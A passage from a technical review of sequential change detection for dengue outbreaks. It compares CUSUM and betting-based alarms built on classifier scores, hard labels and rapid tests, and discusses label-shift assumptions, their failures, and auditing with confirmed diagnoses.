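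Every alarm in the table is a CUSUM except the two repeated tests. The rapid test detects a viral protein called NS1 in the blood.

| Evidence | Delay, false alarm every 500 cases | Delay, false alarm every 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Rapid test | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| Scores, mixture over new shares | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Scores, new share known | 26.3 | 31.7 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.33 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
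| Repeated tests on scores | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.5 | 41.2 | 56.0 |
| Repeated tests on distances | 63.0 | 81.7 |
| Density-ratio estimation | 1,295 | 2,305 |

In the original study, each hospital enrolled about 1.4 children per weekday, and the simulated outbreak would raise that to about three. At a single hospital, the alarm would therefore come after roughly four working days with true labels, nine with scores and ten with hard labels cut at 0.33. False alarms would be about 16 months apart. The charts count cases, not days, so they don't reflect the doubling in the number of patients, which would itself be a sign of an outbreak.

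### What each loss of information costs

Using the classifier's scores instead of true labels adds 14.6 cases to the delay, more than doubling it. Some of the increase occurs because dengue and other fevers look alike, and some because the scores contain errors. Separating the two effects would require comparison with an input oracle, which isn't available because nobody knows the exact distribution of the eight inputs.

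Converting the scores to hard labels at a threshold of 0.33 adds another 4.3 cases, or 16%. Moving the threshold to 0.5 adds 10.7 more. In this outbreak, a child with a score of 0.45 has a likelihood ratio of 1.27, which is evidence for the outbreak, but a threshold of 0.5 labels that child negative, which counts as evidence against it. Classifiers usually use 0.5 by default, so a poor choice of threshold can easily add more cases than the decision to use hard labels.

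Specificity matters even more. The rapid test is about as sensitive as the classifier's hard labels at a cutoff of 0.33, but its specificity is 99%, compared with 82% for the hard labels. Of every 70 children without dengue, the classifier wrongly labels about 13 as positive, and the rapid test fewer than one. The rapid test raises the alarm 11 cases earlier.

Tuan and colleagues also studied a combined test that is positive if either the rapid test or their own classifier is positive. Its sensitivity is 91.6%, which is useful for finding patients who need care, but its specificity is only 75.7%. The combined test is worse than the rapid test alone for detecting an outbreak, because it provides 0.133 nats per case instead of 0.167, which raises the calculated delay from 20 cases to 25.

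Not knowing the new share did not measurably slow detection. The mixture over shares from 0.60 to 0.80 was slightly faster than the chart designed for the true share, 0.68, by between one and about two standard errors. With exact probabilities, the chart designed for the true share should be at least as fast, so the difference is due either to chance or to errors in the scores. The range was also well chosen, since the true share was close to its middle.

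Repeated tests on the scores took 38% longer than the score-based CUSUM to detect the shift. Because they test for any change in the scores, they were also slower than counting hard labels at the better threshold, even though hard labels contain less information.

Density-ratio estimation did worse on the real data than an alarm that goes off at random. Its detection delay was longer than its mean time to false alarm, so it took longer to raise an alarm during an outbreak than on ordinary days.

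### Measured and calculated delays

The dengue study can be used to check the formulas for fixed error rates, because Evans and G'Sell report the sensitivity and specificity of both the rapid test and the hard labels. They don't state whether the charts for these two used corrected weights or treated each result as a confirmed diagnosis, so the table gives both calculations, at a rate of one false alarm every 500 cases.

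| Evidence | Calculated, corrected | Calculated, uncorrected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 13.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Rapid test | 20 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.33 | 34 | 36 | 30.5 |

The measured delay with hard labels is 2.6 times the delay with true labels. The calculated ratio is 2.6 for the corrected chart and 2.7 for the uncorrected one. When false alarms are 1,000 cases apart, the measured ratio rises to 2.8 and the calculated ratios rise to 2.7 and 2.9. The formulas therefore predict well the factor by which the classifier's errors lengthen the delay, including how it increases as false alarms become rarer.

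They are less accurate about the delays themselves. The measured delays for true labels and hard labels are 11% to 15% shorter than the calculated ones. The approximations aren't the main cause of this gap. An exact calculation for a nearly identical chart on true labels gives a delay of 14.2 cases at a false-alarm time of 687, which is still longer than the 12.6 cases the study reports at 700.

One possible cause is that a chart of yes-or-no results can have only certain false-alarm times. If the nearest available threshold gives somewhat fewer than 500 cases between false alarms, the delay will be shorter too. The rapid test's uneven results fit this explanation. Its delay rises by 3.8 cases between false-alarm times of 500 and 700, but by only 1.5 between 700 and 1,000, whereas the formula for the corrected chart gives a rise of about two cases each time. The simulated scores avoid this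 problem because they vary continuously, and for them the formula and the simulation agree.

### A gradual outbreak

Because real outbreaks build up over time, Evans and G'Sell ran a second version in which the share of dengue rises smoothly from 30% to 68% over 100 cases. They compared the mixture with repeated tests on the scores and included the chart with true labels for reference. All three took longer to raise an alarm than in the abrupt outbreak, but still did so reasonably quickly.

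The delay is longer because the early stages of the outbreak count as evidence against a change in a CUSUM designed for the full outbreak. With true labels, the chart climbs on average only when more than 48.9% of children have dengue. If the share rises linearly, it takes about 50 cases to reach that level, more than four times the entire delay in the abrupt outbreak.

### Limits of the dengue study

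The dengue cases before and after the simulated change come from the same group of patients, so label shift holds by construction. Evans and G'Sell also chose inputs that seemed to fit the assumption. The study therefore measures how fast the alarms are when label shift holds, but not whether label shift holds in a real outbreak.

For example, resampling keeps the mix of dengue's four virus types fixed, but one type may dominate an outbreak. Tuan and colleagues found that the rapid test detected 80% of infections with type 1 but only 46% of those with type 2, so the alarm would come later in an outbreak of type 2 than the study suggests.

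The "true" labels may also contain errors. Confirming certain infections required a second blood sample, which the researchers collected from only a random 10% of children who were not hospitalized, so some children counted as negative may have had dengue.

Random draws also make the cases independent. Evans and G'Sell argue that independence is a reasonable approximation for dengue, because the disease doesn't spread by close contact and mosquitoes typically take about a week to pass it on. But children from the same neighbourhood could still fall ill together, and the study doesn't test how much that would increase false alarms.

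Finally, the results come from one classifier trained on one set of 1,000 patients. The standard error of 0.16 cases for the score-based chart measures variation between simulated outbreaks, not between training sets. Evans and G'Sell's 2020 study used 50 training samples of 2,000 labelled cases each, which gives an idea of the variation between training sets. For a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and a fixed threshold, the middle 80% of delays ranged from 38 to 43 cases with well-separated classes (AUC 0.93) and from 117 to 186 with heavily overlapping ones (AUC 0.69). The dengue classifier's AUC of 0.8 lies between those two values, and it was trained on half as many labelled cases.

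## When the classes themselves change

All the alarms for label shift rely on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Suppose instead that another fever starts to circulate, one that often resembles dengue in a blood test, and the classifier's specificity falls from 0.82 to 0.72. The true share of dengue is still 0.30, but the predicted-positive rate rises from 0.336 to

q = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.406.

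With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated share of (0.406 − 0.18)/0.52 = 0.43. The corrected chart for the full outbreak, set to give a false alarm every 500 cases, would now give one about every 130. A chart designed for a smaller outbreak, in which the share rises to 0.40, would climb steadily because 0.406 is above its break-even rate of 0.362.

The two kinds of change can also cancel each other out. If the share of dengue rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.57, the predicted-positive rate stays at exactly 0.336, and the chart shows no sign of either change.

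Something similar could happen with the rapid antigen test, which detected only 46% of infections with dengue virus type 2 in the study by Tuan and colleagues. On ordinary days, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, the test is positive for 21.7% of children. If type 2 then replaced the other types, the positive rate wouldn't exceed 21.7% until more than 46% of the children had dengue.

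### Why hard labels can't separate the two

A stream of independent yes-or-no labels has only one property to measure, the rate q. That rate depends on three unknowns, the share, the sensitivity and the specificity, so many combinations fit it equally well:

| Explanation for q = 0.406 | Share of dengue | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More children have dengue | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
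| Another fever resembles dengue | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Dengue has become easier to recognise | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

A positive call has the same probability under each explanation, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1. With data from a million more children, we could estimate q very precisely, but the data wouldn't make one explanation more likely than another.

Having all the inputs doesn't solve the problem in general. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two possible worlds in which the inputs have the same distribution but the labels don't. A method that uses no labels must behave identically in both. More unlabelled cases only improve the estimate of the input distribution.

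### What the scores can add

Under label shift, the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the two old class distributions, which a clinic can check without labels. If the clinic sorts the scores into b groups, it observes b − 1 independent rates and uses one to estimate the mixing proportion. It can use the other b − 2 to test the label shift assumption. With hard labels, b = 2, so no rates remain for the test.

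In the earlier example with three groups of children, whose chances of dengue are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, the middle group makes up 20% of both classes. Under label shift it must therefore remain 20% of all patients, however large the outbreak. Suppose the other fevers change so that the three groups make up 48%, 27% and 25% of patients. Judging by the top group's increase from 20% to 25%, the share of dengue would seem to have risen to 0.39. But among 1,000 children, the middle group would have 270 members instead of the 200 expected under label shift, a difference of more than five standard errors.

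*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses the same idea for medical images. If a test finds a difference between the old and new data, the method estimates the new disease prevalence, adjusts for it and tests again. It attributes the difference to prevalence alone if the second result is not significant, and otherwise concludes that the images themselves have changed. A small batch can pass the second test because it has too few cases to reveal the remaining difference.

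The check can't detect some changes, no matter how many cases there are. Suppose 19% of the children without dengue now have a new illness that produces exactly the same blood counts as dengue. Specificity falls to 0.72, as in the first example, but the scores are still a perfect mixture of the two classes' original scores, with an apparent dengue share of 0.43. So the check can disprove label shift but can't confirm it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes more generally that nobody can verify such assumptions without labels from the new data.

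### A simulation in which the classes move

Evans and G'Sell also tested their alarms on simulations that break the label shift assumption. The share of positives again rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the two classes' average inputs change as well. These averages start at 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives, and they move closer together, meet or swap sides.

The table gives the results when both classes have a variance of 1 and false alarms are about 500 cases apart. The delays are measured, and those in the first row come from the simulations where label shift holds. The second and third columns are calculated for an exact classifier with its threshold at the old class share.

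| New averages (negatives, positives) | Sensitivity and specificity | Change in log evidence per case | Delay, score-based CUSUM | Delay, repeated tests on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5 (label shift) | 86% | +0.108 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.5, 1 | 64% | +0.025 | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 50% | −0.027 | 184 | 92.1 |
| 1, 0.5 | 36% | −0.082 | 541 | 177 |

The score-based chart responds when cases look more like typical positives overall. Under label shift, the average input rises from 0.60 to 1.05. In the last row it rises only to 0.65, because the movement of the classes cancels most of the new share's effect. The chart tends to fall in both of the last two rows, so only a chance run of high scores can raise the alarm. Its delay of 541 cases is no better than its mean time to false alarm.

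These changes are not hard to detect in principle, since a CUSUM with the exact distributions needed only 23 to 29 cases to detect them. The repeated tests did better than the score-based chart because they compare the whole distribution of scores. When the two classes move closer together, scores near 0 and 1 become rarer, and the tests can detect this even if the average hardly changes.

Evans and G'Sell conclude that their score-based chart still performs well under mild violations of label shift. In the mildest case, it was only 9% slower than the repeated tests, and it was slightly faster than them when the positives had a variance of 2 or 4. But it took 2.4 times as long to detect the change as it did under label shift. This violation is mild only compared with the other two, since it reduces sensitivity and specificity from 86% to 64%. Under the two larger violations, the chart was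 slower than the repeated tests at every variance.

The simulations also count every alarm after the change as a success. A change in the classes alone could set off the alarm, but the simulations don't test this because the share of positives rises in all of them. If the negatives' average moved from 0 to 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the chart would climb by about 0.033 nats per case, faster than in the mildest violation in the table. Health authorities would then respond to an outbreak that didn't exist.

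### Dengue classifiers in five countries

In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) examined how much the classes differ between real groups of patients. They fitted a logistic regression on age, white blood cell count and platelet count to data from each of five countries. The table shows how well each model classified patients from its own country. Thailand has two rows because the children there had two blood tests.

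| Patients | Share with dengue | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, children | 30% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Indonesia, all ages | 31% | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Philippines, all ages | 16% | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Thailand, children, earlier test | 61% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Thailand, children, later test | 61% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
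| Malaysia, adults | 45% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Differences of this size matter for a monitor. If the true share of dengue is 30%, the Indonesian error rates give 34% positive calls and the Malaysian ones give 47%. Correcting the 47% with the Indonesian error rates would produce an estimate of 50%. But each row has its own model and threshold, so the table doesn't show how a single classifier's error rates would change.

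The researchers also tested each model on the other countries' patients, and the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. The lowest value came from a model trained on Thai children and tested on Indonesians aged 1 to 98. When the age ranges were similar, every AUC was above 0.75, but sensitivity and specificity were still often very unequal at the old threshold.

If label shift explained the differences between countries, adjusting the scores to the new share of dengue should make them more accurate. Lu and colleagues made this adjustment with Bayes' rule, using the true share in each test set, and the fit improved in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data. This suggests that label shift is a useful approximation for many pairs, but the other eight are evidence against assuming it everywhere.

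A clinic wouldn't know the true share, and none of the three methods for estimating it from the predictions was consistently reliable. The median estimate was 28% too high with the confusion-matrix method and 20% too high with expectation-maximisation. Averaging the unadjusted scores gave a median error of less than 2%, but this method may be less accurate than that figure suggests. Unadjusted scores pull the estimate towards the training share, which is too high for some test sets and too low for others, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in a median.

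The Bangladeshi data in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Dengue Infection Using Clinical and Hematological Data* (Naimeen and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) differ even more. With the same eight inputs, models reached an AUC of about 0.64 on one hospital's patients from 2024 and 0.90 on patients from other hospitals in 2025. The researchers suspect that differences in data quality may be partly responsible.

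### Changes over time in one place

A clinic that monitors its own patients should see smaller differences than those between countries. But the "not dengue" class contains different illnesses, and their proportions can change with the seasons. Suppose the classifier has a specificity of 0.90 for respiratory infections and 0.50 for other fevers. If 80% of the children without dengue have respiratory infections, the overall specificity is 0.82. If that proportion drops to 55%, the overall specificity falls to 0.72, even though the symptoms of each illness are the same.

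*The Diagnosis of Dengue in Patients Presenting With Acute Febrile Illness* (Ming, Tuan et al., 2022) reports a four-year study of 8,100 children in southern Vietnam. The researchers tested a classifier on successive 30-day windows, and the reliability of its positive and negative calls varied considerably. They attribute this to changes in the prevalence of dengue and in the mix of other illnesses. A change in prevalence alone can change the reliability of a call even when sensitivity and specificity are constant, so the result doesn't establish that the label shift assumption failed. The researchers had no diagnoses of the other illnesses that they could use to separate the two causes.

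More direct evidence comes from a large dengue outbreak in Taiwan in 2015. Ho, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing machine learning with case-control models to identify confirmed dengue cases*, studied 4,894 emergency patients at one hospital. Their classifiers' sensitivity was about 93% before the peak of the outbreak, compared with about 90% overall, and specificity was higher during and after the peak. Lower sensitivity and higher specificity both reduce the number of positive calls, so they would hide part of a rise in dengue.

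Studies of other diagnostic tests suggest that specificity can instead fall as prevalence rises. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. At that rate, the rise from 0.30 to 0.68 in the running example would reduce specificity by 4 to 19 points. The outbreak would be easier to detect, but the clinic would overestimate the new share, at 70% to 80%. Since the direction of the change varies, a clinic can't safely apply a standard correction.

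### Letting a few inputs change too

A less restrictive assumption is that the class shares and a few of the inputs change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. Let x_I be the inputs that may shift and x_R the rest. The assumption is that

f(x_R | x_I, Y) stays the same.

If no inputs may shift, this is ordinary label shift. If only age may shift, label shift holds within each age group, but the age mix can change and dengue can increase more in one group than in another. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of dengue cases in older children and 50% in younger ones. If two thirds of the dengue patients are older, its overall sensitivity is 70%. If an outbreak among younger children then makes the number of dengue patients equal in the two groups, overall sensitivity falls to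 65%, although sensitivity within each group hasn't changed.

A clinic that knows age is the only shifting input can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to each age group. This works if the classifier's J is nonzero in every group, so the other inputs must still help distinguish dengue from other fevers among children of the same age.

If the clinic doesn't know which inputs have shifted, it must also rule out competing explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the new distribution is identifiable, meaning that the unlabelled inputs determine the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The condition applies to the true set of shifting inputs paired with any alternative set of the allowed size. When the values of all the inputs in either set are fixed, the densities of the remaining inputs for the different classes must be linearly independent. With two classes,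 this means that neither density is a constant multiple of the other. The two sets may not overlap, and some inputs must remain outside both, so fewer than half of the inputs can be allowed to shift. For the dengue classifier's eight inputs, the limit is three.

*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) restates the condition as a requirement that a confusion matrix be invertible at almost every value of the fixed inputs. The paper's two-class version requires only that the remaining inputs add information for some patients. That is too weak, because in a group where those inputs add nothing, J is zero and the share of dengue could be anything.

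Chen and colleagues estimate the shift by reweighting the old labelled cases to match the new inputs, using weights that can depend only on the label and a few features. In one test on COVID-19 data, the share of positives rose from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while the confusion-matrix method, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3.

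They also tested their method on three real data sets divided by state or year. The version for continuous inputs had average errors of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the confusion-matrix method. The version for discrete inputs was better on two data sets and slightly worse on the third. They estimated accuracy from large batches, so the results don't show how quickly an alarm based on the same assumption would respond.

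Choosing the inputs is difficult. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls this an open problem when theory doesn't suggest an answer, and Tasche found inconsistencies in the original algorithms that could prevent them from reaching the best solution. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a narrower model that sets certain inputs, such as age, apart in advance. The model lets the chance of disease at each age change, but assumes that the symptoms at a given age and disease status stay the same. Neither model would help with a new illness that looks exactly like dengue at every age.

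### Auditing a few true labels

The clinic can distinguish a rise in dengue from a fall in specificity by confirming some diagnoses with laboratory tests. Suppose an alarm sounds and the predicted-positive rate is 0.406. If dengue prevalence has risen to 43%, 75% of the children called positive have the disease, compared with only 52% if specificity has fallen instead. Testing about 34 randomly chosen children from those called positive would give an 80% chance of telling these explanations apart at the 5% significance level. If the clinic sampled from all the children instead, it would need to test about 95 for the same chance.

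The clinic has to check negative calls as well as positive ones. In the earlier example where the changes cancel, dengue rises to 40% and sensitivity falls to 0.57. The proportion of positive calls that are correct rises only from 62.5% to 68%, but the proportion of negative calls that are really dengue nearly doubles, from 14% to 26%. Testing about 71 children called negative would give an 80% chance of detecting this. Because the predicted-positive rate doesn't change, no alarm would prompt the clinic to run those tests, so it has to audit routinely.

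A random audit of both groups also gives a direct estimate of the share of dengue:

share = q × (fraction of positive calls with dengue) + (1 − q) × (fraction of negative calls with dengue).

This formula doesn't require label shift or knowledge of the old error rates. With 100 confirmed diagnoses, divided between the groups in proportion to their size, the standard error before an outbreak is about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 without the classifier's calls.

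If the clinic confirms one child in ten through routine audits and puts only those diagnoses into a CUSUM, it will detect the full outbreak after about 65 children, with a false alarm every 500 children on average. The corrected chart on hard labels takes about 34, but only if the error rates haven't changed. Running both would give the clinic a fast alarm and a slower one that doesn't depend on the classifier, but it would raise more false alarms than running either alone.

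Ming and colleagues instead used diagnoses from the previous 30 days to reset the classifier's threshold, which kept the median reliability of negative calls at 91% over the following week. This helps with diagnosis, but moving the threshold also changes sensitivity, specificity and q₀, so a clinic that does it should keep a second, fixed threshold for monitoring.

The audited cases must be a random sample, which ordinary medical records don't provide. In the Taiwanese hospital, 1,302 of 6,368 patients with a dengue-like illness never had a dengue test, and doctors are more likely to order one when they suspect the disease. Waiting for test results also adds to the delay. Tests for the virus's RNA typically take one or two days, according to Lu and colleagues, and a hospital that enrols three children a day would enrol about six more during a two-day wait.

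## 2021 to 2026: alarms by betting and the separability they need

A likelihood-ratio chart needs a complete model of the data before and after the change. Since about 2021, statisticians have designed alarms that require fewer assumptions by treating the evidence for a change as a gambler's winnings.

### Evidence as winnings

The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each case, bets on which label the classifier will give it. The bets can depend on all the earlier cases, but they must be set so that the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average while nothing has changed.

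The corrected chart already follows this rule. It multiplies the wealth by 1.59 for a positive call and by 0.70 for a negative one. The multiplier averages 1 before the outbreak and 1.18 during it.

Ville's inequality implies that if nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Lorden's proof for the CUSUM used this bound for likelihood ratios, but the bound holds for any bet that follows the rule. Statisticians call wealth of this kind an e-process.

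*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* describes a bet that combines labelled cases with predicted labels. The bet's limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the predictions are, and poor predictions can only make the wealth grow more slowly. The method needs some labelled cases in every batch, which the dengue clinic doesn't have.

### Restarting the bet at every case

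A single bet that starts long before an outbreak will have lost nearly all its value by the time the outbreak begins, as a likelihood-ratio product does without a reset.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) therefore start a new one-unit bet at every case. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain why this controls false alarms. While nothing has changed, the total wealth can't exceed the total investment on average, so raising an alarm when the total wealth reaches 1/α gives a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/α cases.

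The guarantee holds whether the monitor adds up the bets, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, or takes the largest, as in the CUSUM, but it is very cautious for the CUSUM. With a threshold of 500, the corrected chart would give a false alarm only about every 6,200 cases and detect the outbreak after about 64. With a threshold chosen to give a false alarm every 500 cases, it would detect the outbreak after only 34.

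When the new distribution is unknown, the gambler can divide each unit among several bets, as in the mixture over candidate shares. Wang and Xie note that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and on how different the old and new distributions could be.

### A bet on the most frequent prediction

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies betting to a classifier's hard labels. Hsu and Shekhar train the classifier on old samples from several distributions, one of which represents normal conditions, to recognise which distribution a case comes from. The monitor knows neither the distributions nor the classifier's error rates.

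Before each new case, the gambler finds the label that the classifier has predicted most often so far. If it is the normal label, the gambler doesn't bet. Otherwise, the gambler makes an even-money bet that the next prediction will be this label and not the normal one. With a bet of size b, the wealth is multiplied by

- 1 + b if the prediction is the most frequent label,
- 1 − b if it is the normal label,
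- 1 if it is any other label.

The gambler doesn't know the best b, so the method averages the wealth over all sizes from 0 to 1.

For this to work, the classifier must predict each distribution's label more often than any other label on data from that distribution, a condition Hsu and Shekhar call separability. While the data are normal, the classifier most often predicts the normal label, so the bet loses money on average. After a change, the classifier most often predicts the new distribution's label, and the bet makes money.

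Let Δ be the probability of the new label after the change minus the probability of the normal label after the change. Restarting the bet at every case gives a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/α, and a worst-case detection delay of order

log(1/(αΔ)) / Δ².

The bound grows quickly as the gap Δ shrinks. The method also identifies the new distribution, because the most frequent label eventually becomes the correct one and stays so.

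As printed, the restarted version's formula finds the most frequent label by counting from the start of the stream, but each new bet needs its own count. If the dengue clinic had 1,000 ordinary cases before the outbreak, negative calls would stay in the majority for about another 4,900 cases, and the gambler wouldn't bet until then. In the paper's simulations the change came at the tenth case, so counting from the start would hardly have mattered.

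### When the delay bound can't be improved

Hsu and Shekhar give an example in which their upper bound on the delay has the best possible order. The classifier predicts the new label for 37% of cases before the change and 90% after it. The information per case is 0.62 nats and Δ² is 0.64, so Lorden's lower bound has almost the same form as the upper bound.

However, for any fixed pair of rates, both limits are constant multiples of log(1/α) when false alarms are rare. The example therefore shows that Δ² can be close to the information per case, but not that it usually is. In the running example, the hard labels contain 18 times as much information as one would estimate from Δ². Hsu and Shekhar leave open whether their test is optimal in general.

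### Tests on images and simulated data

The image test used CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the normal distribution and automobiles and birds as the alternatives. The classifier labeled 81% of birds "bird" and 14% "airplane", so Δ was 0.67. The other test used three ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions with similar means, and Δ was 0.36. For each of ten values of α, the researchers ran 300 streams from one alternative and measured the average time to an alarm.

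The times followed the predicted curve after the researchers scaled it to fit each experiment. This supports the predicted dependence on α but not on Δ, because the scaling could hide any error in the latter. The method identified the birds in every run. With the normal distributions, it sometimes chose the wrong alternative, and did so more often when the threshold was low.

A separate test of change detection used two normal distributions and a classifier that was about 93% accurate. The detection delays again followed the scaled curve. Hsu and Shekhar didn't measure the time to a false alarm, because false alarms are so rare that measuring it would have required very long simulations.

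In the image test, every stream contained only one kind of object, so the label shift was a change in the share of birds from 0 to 100%. If 40% of the images were birds and the rest airplanes, "airplane" would still be the most frequent prediction, at 58%, and the method would not detect the birds.

### What separability requires of a label shift

To use this method for label shift, the clinic can treat "negative" as the label for its ordinary mix of patients and "positive" as the label for the outbreak mix. The condition then becomes

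q₀ < 1/2 < q₁.

Positive calls must be a minority before the change and a majority after it. In the running example they rise from 33.6% to 53.4%, so the condition only just holds. The gap, computed from unrounded rates, is Δ = 0.534 − 0.466 = 0.067. With α = 1/500, the expression for the delay gives about 2,000 cases, up to a constant factor, compared with about 15 for the birds. With the constants from the proof included, the guarantee for the clinic is only that the average delay is below about 270,000 cases.

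The method can't detect an outbreak at this clinic unless the true share of dengue rises above 61.5%, the level at which half the calls are positive. It would miss a rise from 30% to 60%.

A rise in positives from 1% to 5% of cases also goes undetected. With the earlier classifier for rare positives, positive calls increase from 5.9% to 9.3% and remain a small minority. A perfect classifier would also miss the rise, because 5% is still a minority. If the software produced scores, one could lower the threshold until almost half the ordinary cases were called positive. But even if every true positive scored above that threshold, the fivefold increase in positives would raise the share of cases called positive by only two percentage points.

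Hsu and Shekhar also calculate how much the data can differ from the training data before separability fails. One version of their result requires the probability of every set of predicted labels to change by less than half the smallest gap. In their simulation, a shift in both distributions reduced the gap from 0.97 to 0.83, and the test still worked but took longer. The clinic can tolerate far less change, since half its smallest gap is 3.4 percentage points. If sensitivity fell from 0.70 to 0.65, positive calls would no longer be a majority during the outbreak.

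### Betting against the known rate

The clinic can do much better by using its old predictions. It knows roughly what fraction of calls are positive on ordinary days, and it can bet that this fraction has risen. Let x be 1 for a positive call and 0 for a negative one. A bet of size b against the rate c multiplies the wealth by

1 + b(x − c).

Choosing c = q₀ makes the average factor exactly 1 before the change. Afterwards it is

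1 + b(q₁ − q₀) = 1 + b · J · (p₁ − p₀).

If J is above zero, any rise in the true share therefore makes the bet profitable on average, and the log of the wealth also grows on average if b is small enough. This holds even if positive calls remain a minority and the classifier is inaccurate. With the best b, the betting method is the same as the corrected chart, which detects the rise from 1% to 5% after about 119 cases when false alarms are 500 cases apart.

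With two labels, Hsu and Shekhar's even-money bet is the same bet with c = 1/2. The value of c determines which ordinary rates the guarantee covers and how fast the wealth can grow. The table shows this for the full outbreak, with the best bet size in each row.

| Bet against a rate of | Guarantee holds if the ordinary rate is | Growth per case, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 33.6% | at most 33.6% | 0.082 |
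| 37.8% | at most 37.8% | 0.050 |
| 50% | at most 50% | 0.0023 |

The middle row is for a clinic that estimated q₀ from 500 old cases and added two standard errors for protection. This slows the growth by about 40%, while betting against 50% slows it 36-fold.

Most of that last delay comes from the high threshold that the guarantee requires. The earlier chart, which moves one level up or down for each call, works like a series of small even-money bets that break even when half the calls are positive. With its alarm at level 7, the chart has a false alarm every 699 cases on average at this clinic and a detection delay of 41 cases, both calculated exactly. But the clinic can choose that level only because it knows its ordinary rate.

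A bet can also test a specific correction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a bet whose winnings grow when a proposed label shift fits the incoming data better than no shift does. The bet can confirm that the correction is consistent with the data, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift. For that, the paper recommends methods such as the confusion-matrix correction.

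### Three conditions compared

Separability in Hsu and Shekhar's sense is different from having separable classes, where the inputs determine the class, and from having an invertible confusion matrix, which for two classes means that J isn't zero.

| Condition | Dengue clinic, rise from 30% to 68% | Perfect classifier, rise from 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separable classes | fails | holds |
| Positive calls go from minority to majority | barely holds | fails |
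| Invertible confusion matrix | holds | holds |

Neither of the first two conditions implies the other. Separable classes, which allow a good enough classifier to match the label oracle, can have any shares. Hsu and Shekhar's condition depends on the shares but allows the classes to overlap. It requires the predicted-positive rate to change, so J can't be zero. A nonzero J is the weakest of the three conditions and is enough for detection if the clinic knows q₀.

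### Alarming only when errors rise

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should ignore a shift unless it makes the model noticeably worse. In one of their examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the classes are far enough apart that a good classifier still makes few mistakes, so an alarm would only lead to unnecessary retraining.

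Their method uses true labels, which may arrive late. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the old error rate and a lower confidence limit for the new one. The lower limit is a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the monitor checks it. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. A single test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm. If a new test starts at every case, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

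They tested it on two overlapping classes, one of which started at 25% of cases, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The best classifier for the original mix has a calculated error rate of 12.7%, and the increase in that rate exceeds the tolerance once the class's share reaches about 44%. The test needed fewer cases the further the share rose above that level. It also worked when the share increased in steps from 25% to 85%, although this required a confidence sequence that allows the error rate to change over time.

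For the dengue clinic, this aim conflicts with detecting an outbreak. The error rate of its hard labels is

(1 − Se) · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p),

which rises from 21.6% to 26.2% in the full outbreak. With a tolerance of five points, the method would treat the outbreak as harmless. The rapid antigen test is more accurate, but its error rate would rise from 9.7% to 20.7%, enough to count as harmful. If a classifier's sensitivity is higher than its specificity, an outbreak even reduces its error rate.

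Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors with estimates. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case, and count a case as suspicious if the predicted error is above a chosen threshold. The monitor then tracks the share of suspicious cases. Their proof assumes that suspicious cases with low true error don't become more common over time.

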